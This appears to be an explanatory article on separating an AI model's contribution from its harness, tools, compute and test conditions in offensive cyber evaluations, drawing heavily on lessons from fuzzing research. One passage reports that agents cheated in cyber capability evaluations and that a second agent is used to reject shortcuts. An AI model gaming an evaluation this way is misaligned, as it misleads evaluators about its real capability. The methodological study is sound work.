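# Separating model capability from harness, compute and tools in offensive cyber evaluations

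## What an offensive cyber evaluation measures

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can find flaws in software, turn those flaws into attacks, or break into a network that the testers have built for the purpose. AI companies run such tests on their models before release. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own, and university groups publish sets of tasks, called benchmarks, that anyone can use. Public reports usually describe the result as something the model did. In early December 2026, for example, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 of its runs.

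A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. It needs other software to run a program or connect to a server, and somebody has to write that software, pay for the computing and set up the target. A successful attack in an evaluation depends on all of these, and finding out how much the model contributed takes further work.

### How a model becomes an agent

An agent is a model that other software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text that includes a command, such as a search through source files. The harness extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, the time runs out, or the run reaches a limit on rounds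 or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, puts this into symbols. A harness $h$ is a triple of procedures, $(C, U, T)$. At each turn, $C$ selects what the model sees from the current state of the task. The model $m$ performs only the next step, sampling a response from a distribution that depends on what it saw. $U$ then carries out the response and updates the state, and $T$ decides whether to stop. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of model and harness.

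Happe and Cito's *Cochise* (2026) presents a harness for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network) in just 630 lines of code. A planner keeps a list of tasks, chooses the next one and hands it to an executor. The executor issues commands to a Linux machine inside the test network, reads the output and corrects its own mistakes. When it considers the task complete or reaches its limit on rounds, it returns a summary. The harness then discards the executor and its memory, and starts a fresh one for the next task. Happe and Cito chose to divide the work this way, wipe the memory and limit the rounds, and any of these choices can change how far a run gets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the more general point that a model that never finishes a long task in a bare harness may finish it in one that tracks its progress and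 retries failed steps.

### The main kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each challenge is a puzzle that tests a particular skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports a 73% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

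Other tests use real software and bugs that its maintainers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 of these bugs from 188 projects. The agent receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the bug, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best combinations of model and harness succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025. That figure is now out of date. In November 2026, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models small enough to run on a single graphics card succeeded in up to 21 of 30 runs on a ten-task subset.

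If the evaluator withholds the description, the task becomes an open search, and the agent may find a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Wang and colleagues ran agents this way on 431 open-source projects and found 25 zero-days. An open search has no complete list of bugs to check against, so nobody can say what fraction the agents missed. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) uses 920 known vulnerabilities, so evaluators can count misses, and it lengthens the task by requiring the agent to find each flaw, trigger it and then write the patch.

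Exploit-writing tests measure whether an agent can turn a bug that crashes a program into a working attack. In *ExploitGym* (2026), by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, the agent gets an input that triggers a known flaw in an ordinary program, a browser component or the Linux kernel, and has to make the target run unauthorised code. Evaluators can switch standard defences on or off. *ExploitGym* reports results for model-harness pairs. Within two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code produced working exploits for 157 of 898 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI did so for 120.

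The largest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain many steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's ranges before Zero Energy, the network in the December news, contained a deliberately weak path for the agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route to compromise.

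### Who did what in one bug search

Consider an invented case. A company announces that its model found four unknown memory errors in a widely used image library.

An engineer chose the library because image formats are complicated and code that handles them often has bugs, and compiled it with sanitizers, run-time checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The engineer had therefore decided where to look and what would count as a find before the model read any code. A script in the harness then chose the files. It ranked the library's 900 source files by how directly they handle outside data and started a separate run on each of the top 50. In one of those runs, the model read the code and noticed on its own that the code never compared a length field with the size of the memory set aside for the data.

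To check a suspected bug, the model called a debugger. The harness ran the debugger, which printed the contents of memory, and the model interpreted the output. The model then wrote a test input, which failed. The harness returned the error message and allowed another attempt, and the twelfth input crashed the program. The model wrote all twelve inputs, but the compute budget had to allow that many; with a limit of ten, the run would have counted as a failure. The sanitizer confirmed the crash. The 50 runs produced 31 crashes in total. A script grouped them by where in the code they occurred and discarded duplicates, which left six. A human researcher then rejected two as harmless, leaving four.

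Without the model, this arrangement finds nothing. Without the ranking script, the model might have used its whole budget on files with no bugs, and without the last two steps, the company would have announced 31 bugs. Because several parts were necessary, we cannot divide the four bugs into a model's share and a harness's share. We can ask how the count would change if one part were different and the rest stayed the same.

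### The score as a function

It helps to write the result of any such test as

score = *f*(model, harness, tools, compute budget, test conditions, oracle)

The study by García-Carrasco and colleagues is a convenient illustration, because they state nearly everything.

| Term | What it covers | García-Carrasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, with fixed weights | Twelve configurations of the open-weight Qwen models |
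| Harness | Prompts, control loop, memory, division of work among agents, filtering of results | The "pi" coding agent, with CyberGym's own prompt |
| Tools | Programs the agent can call | Read, write and edit files; run shell commands; no compiler |
| Compute budget | Tokens, runs, time and money | Two hours per run, three runs per task |
| Test conditions | Hints, starting access, disabled protections, absence of defenders | Source code and a description of the bug; no internet |
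| Oracle | The check that decides whether a finding is real | The final input crashes the unpatched program and not the patched one |

Many authors, including OpenAI, count the tools as part of the harness, and many call the harness a "scaffold". Listing the tools separately is useful because an evaluator can add a debugger without changing the control loop.

A published score is one value of *f*. If a second model in a second harness scores higher, the difference could come from the model, the harness or any other term that changed. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calls this the attribution problem. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that people read the same number as a fact about the model, a measure of the field's progress and a fact about the agent. They consider only the last reading well defined. They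 also argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. That claim is more contestable, but the attribution problem remains even if it is false.

The terms also affect one another. CyberGym's standard harness stops a run after one hour. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled the limit because one hour disproportionately cut off their slowest models and would have biased the comparison between large and small ones. A large model could have looked worse at finding bugs when it was only slower on that hardware. On one of their ten tasks, the supplied files happened to include a runnable copy of the target, so the agent could test inputs before submitting them. It executed that copy in 27 of 36 runs. On the other nine tasks, it could test inputs only by submitting them.

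The oracle can also fail, because a flag proves that the agent got in but not that it used the intended route. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore also have a second AI agent read each run and reject shortcuts. This precaution seems warranted, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

*f* is also random, so the same agent with the same settings can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark made up of several ranges, also found agents unstable across repeated runs. A score is an average over a sample, which is often small.

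In the Zero Energy test, AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The result is still impressive, and according to Constantin, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network. If the harness, budget and starting access were the same for both, the gap between complete failure and complete success is strong evidence of a difference between the models. It would not show how either model would perform in another harness or against defenders.

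Even a comparison that isolates the model's contribution does not separate the different abilities behind it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled partway through "The Last Ones". AISI could not tell from the record of progress whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A harness with better memory might fix a planning problem but would probably do little for a lack of security skill.

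### The same problem in fuzzing

Security researchers met this difficulty long before language models, when evaluating fuzzers, which are programs that find bugs by running a target on many generated inputs. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) describe the basic procedure in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, or seeds. It repeatedly chooses an input, mutates it (by flipping some bits, say) and runs the target on the result, until it meets a goal or runs out of time. If a run does something interesting, such as reaching code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the mutated input to build on later. This is a random search, and what it finds depends on the seeds, the time allowed, the number of trials and the target program, as well as on the fuzzer's algorithm. A claim that one fuzzer beats another therefore has the same weakness as a claim that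 one model beats another. Klees and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one.

"Harness" has different meanings in fuzzing and AI evaluation. In fuzzing, it is usually the small program that passes each test input to the code under test. Calling that program a "fuzz driver" is clearer and leaves "harness" for the software that runs a model as an agent. An AI agent may well write a fuzz driver, so a single experiment can include both.

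### Why attribution matters

Attribution helps a developer decide where to direct effort. Zhang and colleagues worry that money goes to training better models when a better harness would have produced the gain. Attribution also affects what is safe to publish. Happe and Cito defend the release of Cochise partly by arguing that the offensive capability comes from the underlying models, since their harness is minimal. In their own pilot runs, however, an even simpler harness achieved a first break-in on the same test network but did not get as far as a multi-stage compromise. They fairly treat that as one observation about one pairing of model and harness, but it suggests that even a harness as small as Cochise, at 630 lines of code, can affect the result.

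In its July comparison, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. It described this gap as time for defenders to prepare. AISI had not tuned its setup to the open-weight models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. If a better harness can get an open-weight model several steps further through a network, defenders have less time than the gap between models suggests.

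Regulators and the companies' safety teams attach rules to models. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold by what "a model" can do without human intervention, but the evidence for crossing it comes from agents with tools and budgets. Anthropic's statements that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities without a custom harness concern one of the six terms. A government that restricts a model because of its score would also want to know whether an older, unrestricted model could reach the same score in a better harness.

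## What fuzzing researchers found wrong with their own evaluations

Fuzzers are easier to compare than AI agents because they cost little to run, their old versions usually stay available, and researchers can repeat a trial hundreds of times. Even so, for years researchers published claims that one fuzzer beat another without checking whether the result held for a longer run or a different starting file. When others checked, several results shrank, disappeared or reversed.

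### The 2018 survey

Klees and colleagues read 32 papers, published between 2012 and 2018, that each proposed an improvement to fuzzing. They checked each paper for five things: a sensible baseline (the older fuzzer that the new one is supposed to beat), a representative set of target programs, a measure of success that reflects real bugs, well-chosen settings such as seeds and running time, and enough trials for a statistical test. Every paper fell short on at least one. Seventeen did not mention the number of trials, and Klees and colleagues inferred from context that these had run one each. Of the 15 that reported several trials, 12 did not indicate how much the results varied.

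A gap in a paper's method does not prove its conclusion wrong, so the researchers ran their own comparison, using more than 50,000 CPU hours (one processor working for one hour). They compared AFL, a baseline that 14 of the 32 papers had also used, with AFLFast, a modified AFL that spends more effort on rarely reached paths through a program. They ran both on nm, objdump and cxxfilt, which work with compiled code, and on gif2png and FFmpeg, which process images and video. Each run lasted 24 hours, and most configurations got at least 30 runs.

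With only one trial per fuzzer, chance could reverse the winner. On nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. On gif2png, even with 30 runs, the difference between AFLFast's median of 51 crashes and AFL's 39 was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The length of the run mattered as much. On nm, with three sample files as the starting inputs, no AFL run had found a crash after six hours, while AFLFast had a median of four. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had eight. Both differences were statistically significant. More six-hour runs would therefore have made a researcher more confident that AFLFast was better, even though AFL had found more crashes by 24 hours. Eleven of the surveyed papers used time limits of roughly six hours or less.

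Seeds had the largest effect. On nm, starting from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448. Starting from one small valid file, a compiled "hello world" program, AFLFast found 24 and AFL 23. The advantage originally reported for AFLFast was real, but on this program it depended on starting from an empty file. Nineteen of the 32 papers used non-empty seeds and gave no useful details about them.

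Klees and colleagues also ran an ablation, which means removing one component and measuring the change. They switched off AFL's coverage feedback, which tells it which inputs have reached new code. On FFmpeg with an empty seed, the stripped version found no crashes, while the full AFL found a median of 382.5. With one generated video as the seed, the stripped version found 5,000 and the full AFL found 102. The effect of coverage feedback depended on the seed, which is called an interaction. An ablation with a single seed would have given a misleading answer about what coverage feedback contributes.

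The choice of programs could mislead in the same way. With empty seeds, AFLFast beat AFL on nm, objdump and cxxfilt, roughly matching its original published result, but there was no significant difference on gif2png or FFmpeg. The median paper in the survey tested seven real programs, and most papers gave no reason for their selection.

### Counting crashes instead of bugs

All these figures count crashing inputs, and many different inputs can trigger the same bug. If a program copies data into a space that is too small, almost any input that is long enough will crash it. Most papers therefore used an automatic rule to discard duplicates. Under AFL's rule, a crash is "unique" if the program reached it through a new combination of steps. Another common rule, the stack hash, compares the last few function calls before the crash.

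To test these rules, Klees and colleagues used the repair history of cxxfilt. Developers had fixed most of its bugs since the version in the experiment, so the team built 812 successive versions of the program and ran every crashing input on each of them. If an input stopped crashing the program at some version, the change in that version had presumably fixed the underlying bug. The team checked by hand that each of these changes fixed only one bug. Under AFL's rule, 57,142 of the inputs had counted as unique crashes, but nine patches accounted for all but about a hundred of them.

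Stack hashing did much better but still produced 595 distinct hashes for the nine bugs. About 16% of the hashes also matched crashes from more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug.

Counting bugs instead of crashes changed the comparison between the fuzzers. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about one in ten billion. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and not significantly so. No single run of either fuzzer found all nine bugs. Klees and colleagues concede that their other results, on seeds and running time, might look less dramatic if measured in bugs. A jump from 102 crashes to 5,000 could in principle reflect the same few bugs. The researchers had worked out the repair history needed to count bugs for only one program,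 and the lack of such histories is also why so many papers had relied on crash counts.

### Whether later papers improved

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and read a random sample of 150 in detail.

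Running times had improved, with 56% of the papers including at least one 24-hour experiment, but the statistics were still poor. Sixty-three percent of the papers used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. Twenty percent left out a relevant competing fuzzer. Another 3% did not compare their fuzzer with the one it was built on, so readers cannot tell what the new technique added.

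Eight papers, or 5%, divided computing resources unfairly. In four of them, the new fuzzer could analyse the program or prepare its seeds before the timed run, and then got the same running time as its competitors. Two papers gave the fuzzers different numbers of processor cores, and in one of these the new fuzzer got twice as many. Another paper equalised the number of inputs tried instead of the time, which favours slow fuzzers. In the last paper, the older method got the extra resources. The true share is probably above 5%, because a further 15% of papers did not describe their resources well enough to judge. Schloegel and colleagues also could not measure human effort, such as hours spent tuning only one fuzzer's settings.

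Fifty-nine of the 150 papers claimed CVE numbers, 662 in total, as evidence of practical value. A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so a long list of them looks like independent confirmation. Schloegel and colleagues looked up all 339 numbers claimed by 35 of these papers.

| What had happened to the CVE | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had fixed or acknowledged the bug | 145 | 43% |
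| Entry still reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| Maintainers had ignored the report | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, such as a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

Some of the reserved entries may describe real bugs, so 43% is a lower bound. The problem was concentrated in about half of the papers. Eighteen of the 35 claimed only bugs that developers had fixed, but they accounted for just 67 of the numbers. The other 17 accounted for 272, of which developers had fixed or acknowledged only 78 (29%).

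In 14 cases, researchers had reported bugs in projects that had been abandoned for years or that almost nobody used. Maintainers also tended to ignore faults with little security relevance, such as memory leaks in a program that runs briefly on the user's own machine. One maintainer called such reports "fuzzer fake CVEs". The same questions about who confirmed the bugs and whether anyone uses the software apply to counts of vulnerabilities found by AI models.

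### Why three runs cannot reach 5% significance

Researchers who used a statistical test nearly always chose the Mann-Whitney U test. It pools the results of both fuzzers, ranks them from lowest to highest, and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least this clearly. It suits fuzzing because it does not assume results follow a bell curve.

Suppose that each fuzzer runs three times. There are six results, and the number of ways to choose which three ranks belong to the new fuzzer is

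$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

If the fuzzers are equally good, all 20 arrangements are equally likely. The new fuzzer's clearest possible win is to take the top three ranks. The usual two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which the new fuzzer takes the bottom three, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 10%. A one-sided test counts only the predicted direction, so its smallest possible *p*-value is 1/20, or 5%.

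Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 pieces of code in its three runs and the other covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The fuzzers clearly differ, but the test uses only the order of the results, so a gap of 200 counts no more than a gap of one.

With four runs of each fuzzer there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest two-sided *p*-value falls to 2/70, or about 2.9%. Reaching it requires every run of one fuzzer to beat every run of the other. Twenty-two of the 150 papers applied the test to five or fewer trials, where it can miss all but the clearest differences, so a result of "no significant difference" in those papers is very weak evidence that the fuzzers perform equally well.

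Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten trials and prefer permutation or bootstrap tests, which repeatedly reshuffle or resample the measured results to see what differences chance would produce. These tests can take the size of a difference into account. But with only three trials on each side, a permutation test has just 20 possible arrangements, so researchers still need more trials even with a better test.

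### Three attempts to reproduce published results

Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce parts of the evaluations in eight papers, and could not fully confirm the claims of any paper. These cases show how a result can go wrong in ways that a reader of the paper would not notice. The researchers chose papers that had caught their attention during the survey, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often fuzzing results fail in general.

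MemLock (2020) guides a fuzzer towards inputs that use a lot of memory, to find bugs that exhaust it. Some of these bugs exhaust the stack, the area of memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. The published code lowered the maximum stack size for one target, flex, and the paper did not mention this. With the normal limit restored, MemLock no longer found the crashes that the paper reported for flex.

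The MemLock paper had also measured success by the number of crashes that AFL counted as "unique". Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes on three targets to their causes and found that AFL had discovered four bugs and MemLock three, although MemLock had many more unique crashes. MemLock treats a deeper stack of function calls as progress, which probably helped it collect many versions of the same crash. The paper also listed 26 CVE numbers, but six of them referred to one bug in a small JavaScript engine, mjs, whose maintainers never acknowledged it. Conference reviewers had awarded MemLock's code a "reusable" badge, which means that other researchers can run the code but is little evidence that they will get the same results.

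DARWIN is a 2023 fuzzer whose paper won a distinguished paper award. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn which ways of mutating an input work best on the current target. The paper reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but in the reproduction it had the highest on four of 18. It still ranked above the two older fuzzers overall, though its coverage was only 1.73% higher than AFL's.

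Schloegel and colleagues then replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choice. This second version still changed its preferences among mutations at regular intervals, but it learned nothing from the results. They found no significant difference between it and DARWIN. Any small advantage DARWIN has over AFL may therefore come from varying the mutation preferences at all, or from another implementation detail. The original comparison with AFL could not have revealed this, because AFL differs from DARWIN in more than the learning algorithm. Of the eight cases, this is the most useful for attributing a result to one component, because it shows that the baseline has to keep everything except the part that is supposed to explain the gain.

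FishFuzz, also from 2023, measured coverage in a way that favored its own fuzzer. To measure coverage, researchers add counters to a program and check which ones the fuzzer's saved inputs reach. FishFuzz placed counters in the target's code and also in the memory-error checks that the compiler had added to it. During fuzzing, only FishFuzz used these extra counters, so only FishFuzz saved inputs for reaching them. The paper then used FishFuzz's version of the program to score all the fuzzers. On cxxfilt, an extended version of FishFuzz led AFL++, the improved successor to AFL, by 8.44% with this method and by 1.69% with standard counters.

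FuzzJIT, which tests the compilers inside JavaScript engines, reported covering 16% to 33% more code than its competitor Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues reproduced the comparison, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated copy of Fuzzilli, but could not confirm this. PolyFuzz's published files contained 58 seeds for PolyFuzz on one target and 39 for a competitor. The larger set covered more than three times as much code before any fuzzing began. The PolyFuzz team replied that they had used the same seeds for all fuzzers in the actual evaluation, but they had not kept the files.

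### Which part of a fuzzer produces the gain

A new fuzzer often differs from its baseline in many ways at once. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Angora, which was written from scratch in a different programming language from AFL and combines several new techniques. If Angora beats AFL, the result doesn't show how much each technique contributed. The paper therefore compares only fuzzers that share AFL's code, so that any difference in performance must come from a known change.

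They tested eight configurations on 42 programs from a US government hacking competition, each with exactly one known bug, in 616 experiments that took over 284,000 CPU hours. AFL itself performed best, ahead of the newer fuzzers, when run with an option that skips a stage of systematic, simple changes to an input and goes straight to random mutations. A researcher who compared a new fuzzer with AFL's default settings would have used a baseline that a single command-line option could improve.

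Paaßen and colleagues' rankings also changed with the number of trials. After ten trials, AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and Fairfuzz, another successor to AFL, and AFLFast was clearly behind. After 30 trials, AFL++ had a larger lead and the other three were level. They concluded that researchers with limited computing time should shorten their runs before reducing the number of runs, although runs of less than eight hours could also give misleading results on the programs they tested. The choice of programs also affected the ranking, which differed substantially for some random subsets of 35 of the 42 programs.

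The clearest attribution study concerns fuzzers that use machine learning. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced a fuzzer that trains a neural network to predict which parts of a program an input will reach. A program's behaviour can change abruptly, for instance when one byte determines which branch it takes. The network approximates that behaviour smoothly, so the fuzzer can calculate which input bytes would most affect a chosen branch and change those. MTFuzz and PreFuzz later extended the idea, and all three papers reported large gains.

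*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) retested neural program smoothing on 23 programs, using more than 11 CPU-years and 5.5 GPU-years. The original claims did not hold. Fuzzers without machine learning almost always did better, even though the neural fuzzers used additional hardware.

One reason was that most of these fuzzers trained the network only on branches that some existing input had already reached. The network therefore had no representation of unreached branches and could not be used to target them, although its purpose was to help reach new code. These fuzzers found new branches largely by accident. Nicolae and colleagues also found that the network was poor at predicting rarely reached branches. As far as they knew, no earlier study had checked what the network was learning.

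Other reasons lay in the comparisons. The later papers had left out strong recent fuzzers such as AFL++. The experiments also appeared to pass every input to the target through a file and restart the program each time. Professional users keep the program running and pass it inputs through memory, which can make fuzzing two to 20 times faster. Using the slow method for every fuzzer would have put conventional fuzzers at a greater disadvantage, because they depend on trying an enormous number of inputs, while neural fuzzers spend much of their time on calculations and were slow anyway.

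Nicolae and colleagues then rebuilt NEUZZ as an add-on to AFL++, so that the neural network's inputs and ordinary random mutations could build on each other. The new version, Neuzz++, performed much better than the original, but conventional fuzzers still beat it in nearly every case. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the modern fuzzer around the network. Without the comparison to conventional fuzzers, the improvement could have been credited to machine learning. Building techniques into a common framework makes such checks easier. According to Schloegel and colleagues, AFL++ and a newer framework, LibAFL, both include reimplementations of many published techniques.

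### The standards that followed

Klees and colleagues ended their survey by recommending that evaluators run multiple trials and apply a statistical test; use a range of programs with known bugs; count how many of those bugs the fuzzer finds, with coverage as a secondary measure; document the seeds and try several, including an empty file; and run for at least 24 hours or justify a shorter time, plotting performance throughout. They did not say how many trials are enough, but they used 30. Schloegel and colleagues found that later authors had taken the advice to mean anything from three to 20 trials.

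In 2022, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman studied whether coverage is a good substitute for counting bugs. They found that the two measures correlate strongly, but the best fuzzer by one measure is often not the best by the other, so an evaluation should report both. They also suggested developing a fuzzer on one set of programs and testing it on another, to avoid tuning it to the test programs.

| | Klees and colleagues, 2018 | Böhme and colleagues, 2022 | Schloegel and colleagues, 2024 |
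|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | A range, with known bugs | At least 10, preferably 20 | A representative set, including established benchmarks |
| Trials | Several (30 in their own tests) | At least 10, preferably 20 | At least 10, more if the difference is small |
| Hours per run | At least 24, or a justification | At least 12, preferably 24 | At least 24 |
| Measure | Known bugs first, coverage second | Real bugs and coverage | Ideally both, using standard definitions |
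| Statistics | A significance test | Significance and size of effect | Permutation or bootstrap test, size of effect, uncertainty |

The 2024 guidelines address the failures in the reproductions. If a new fuzzer combines separable ideas, its designers should switch each one on and off individually. All fuzzers should get the same seeds, and authors should report how much code those seeds cover before fuzzing starts, so that nobody credits the fuzzer with that coverage. Authors should name the exact version of every program and baseline, and explain any changes to the target. When a fuzzer finds new bugs in a program that nobody has fuzzed before, the authors should run other modern fuzzers on that program too, since those might find the same bugs. Schloegel and colleagues want maintainers rather than researchers to request CVE numbers, and do not think a paper should need any.

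They also warn about comparing many fuzzers at once. Ten fuzzers make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. They recommend first testing whether any of the fuzzers differ, then running pairwise tests that correct for the number of comparisons.

Shared platforms standardize some of these decisions. FuzzBench, which Google developed, runs fuzzers on a fixed collection of real programs and compares the coverage they achieve. Magma instead measures how well fuzzers find bugs. Its creators put real, previously fixed bugs back into current versions of programs and added a check that signals when an input triggers one. Earlier collections such as LAVA-M relied on artificial bugs. These bugs followed a simple pattern, so some fuzzers eventually found all of them. In the 2024 survey, 61% of papers still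 used no standard benchmark, 10% used FuzzBench and 4% used Magma.

### When the shared platform is wrong

Even on a shared platform, 20 trials may be too few. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026) examined nine FuzzBench experiments from the spring of 2021. All nine had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, normally with 20 trials each, so their results should have agreed. The ranking by median coverage stayed the same on only one program. On another, a fuzzer that came second in one experiment came ninth in a repeat. A paper that reported only one of the nine experiments would still have looked sound. Some of the changes in rank mean little, because on several programs all the fuzzers reached almost the same coverage.

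Two fuzzing runs that start identically and use the same random numbers can still diverge. Fuzzers in the AFL family spend more time on inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay in the operating system can change which input comes next. That choice affects all the inputs the fuzzer builds afterwards.

Zhang, Malmain and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that each fuzzer needs:

$$n \approx \frac{1.80}{\left(\Phi\left(\frac{P}{\sqrt{2}\,CV}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

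*P* is the improvement the researcher hopes to detect, as a percentage. *CV*, the measure of noise, is the standard deviation of the results as a percentage of their mean. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the constant allows for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real improvement. If the noise is 10%, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 27 runs per fuzzer, and detecting a 5% improvement takes about 94. Across the 2021 data, 20 runs were enough to separate only 55% of the pairs of fuzzers. For 15% of the pairs, even combining all nine experiments, which gave more than 100 runs per fuzzer, was not enough.

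They suggest short pilot experiments to find programs on which fuzzers differ clearly, followed by a larger experiment on those programs, rather than asking researchers to run thousands of trials. This saves computing time, but authors could end up selecting the programs that suit their fuzzer.

More runs do not help if the platform counts incorrectly. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, February 2026) examined FuzzBench's coverage measurement and found problems at every stage. The study began after one branch in the database SQLite appeared to have run about 18 quintillion times. To save effort, the measuring software calculates some branch counts instead of recording them, for example by subtracting the number of times a condition held from the number of times the program checked it. Two parts of SQLite had tried to update a counter at the same time and lost an increment,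 so the subtraction gave −1. The software cannot store negative numbers, so it recorded the largest possible positive one. FuzzBench could therefore mark a branch as covered when no input had reached it.

A different fault affected scoring on HarfBuzz, a library for arranging text. Its test setup deliberately makes some memory requests fail, and which ones fail depends on what the program has already processed. FuzzBench replays a fuzzer's saved inputs in order of size rather than in the order the fuzzer tried them, so the same inputs can reach different code during scoring than they did during fuzzing.

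HarfBuzz also relies on templates, code that the compiler copies and adapts for different types of data. FuzzBench combines the copies into one summary. Under that rule, LibAFL led with a median of 11,073 branches to AFL++'s 10,920. When Holl and colleagues counted each copy separately, AFL++ led by 21,044 to 21,042.5. That is effectively a tie, so the more important effect is that LibAFL's lead of 153 branches disappeared because of a counting decision that few FuzzBench users would have known about.

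These early results cover three of FuzzBench's 23 programs. Holl and colleagues published their plan before completing the experiments, and they have not yet established whether the faults would change the conclusions of earlier papers. They still recommend FuzzBench because it measures coverage independently of the fuzzers' own counters, so no fuzzer gets the kind of advantage that FishFuzz had. However, its public service has become less useful for checking old results. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues could no longer get coverage reports from it in 2025, so they had to use data from 2021.

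## Experiments that separate the model from the harness

Schloegel and colleagues measured how much DARWIN's learning algorithm contributed by replacing it with random choice and leaving the rest of the fuzzer unchanged. Evaluators can test an AI agent the same way, by changing the model and keeping the harness, or the reverse. However, the effect of changing the model may depend on the harness, and the effect of changing the harness may depend on the model.

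Suppose evaluators test an old and a new model on the same hacking tasks, running each model in both a simple and a strong harness, with the same tools, budget and test conditions. The success rates below are invented.

| | Simple harness | Strong harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |

The new model in the strong harness beats the old model in the simple one by 50 points, but we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the gain came from the model.

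### One harness, several models

The simplest design runs every model in the same harness. The new model scores 40 points higher than the old one in the simple harness and 20 points higher in the strong harness. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who tried only one harness would see only one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this design a locked-harness protocol and accept it as a valid way to compare models, but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for the harness used.

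The design can also miss an ability because the harness lacks something a model needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant parts of a long run in the model's context. A shared harness without compaction would limit a model that could otherwise keep working for hours, but would have little effect on one that stops early. And if the tasks are so hard that no model solves any of them in the shared harness, the evaluators will find no difference between the models, even if a better harness would have revealed one.

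### One model, several harnesses

Evaluators can instead keep the model fixed and change the harness. In the example, the strong harness raises the old model's score by 30 points and the new model's by 10. A team can use this comparison to choose a harness for the model it already has, but not to predict how much that harness would help another model.

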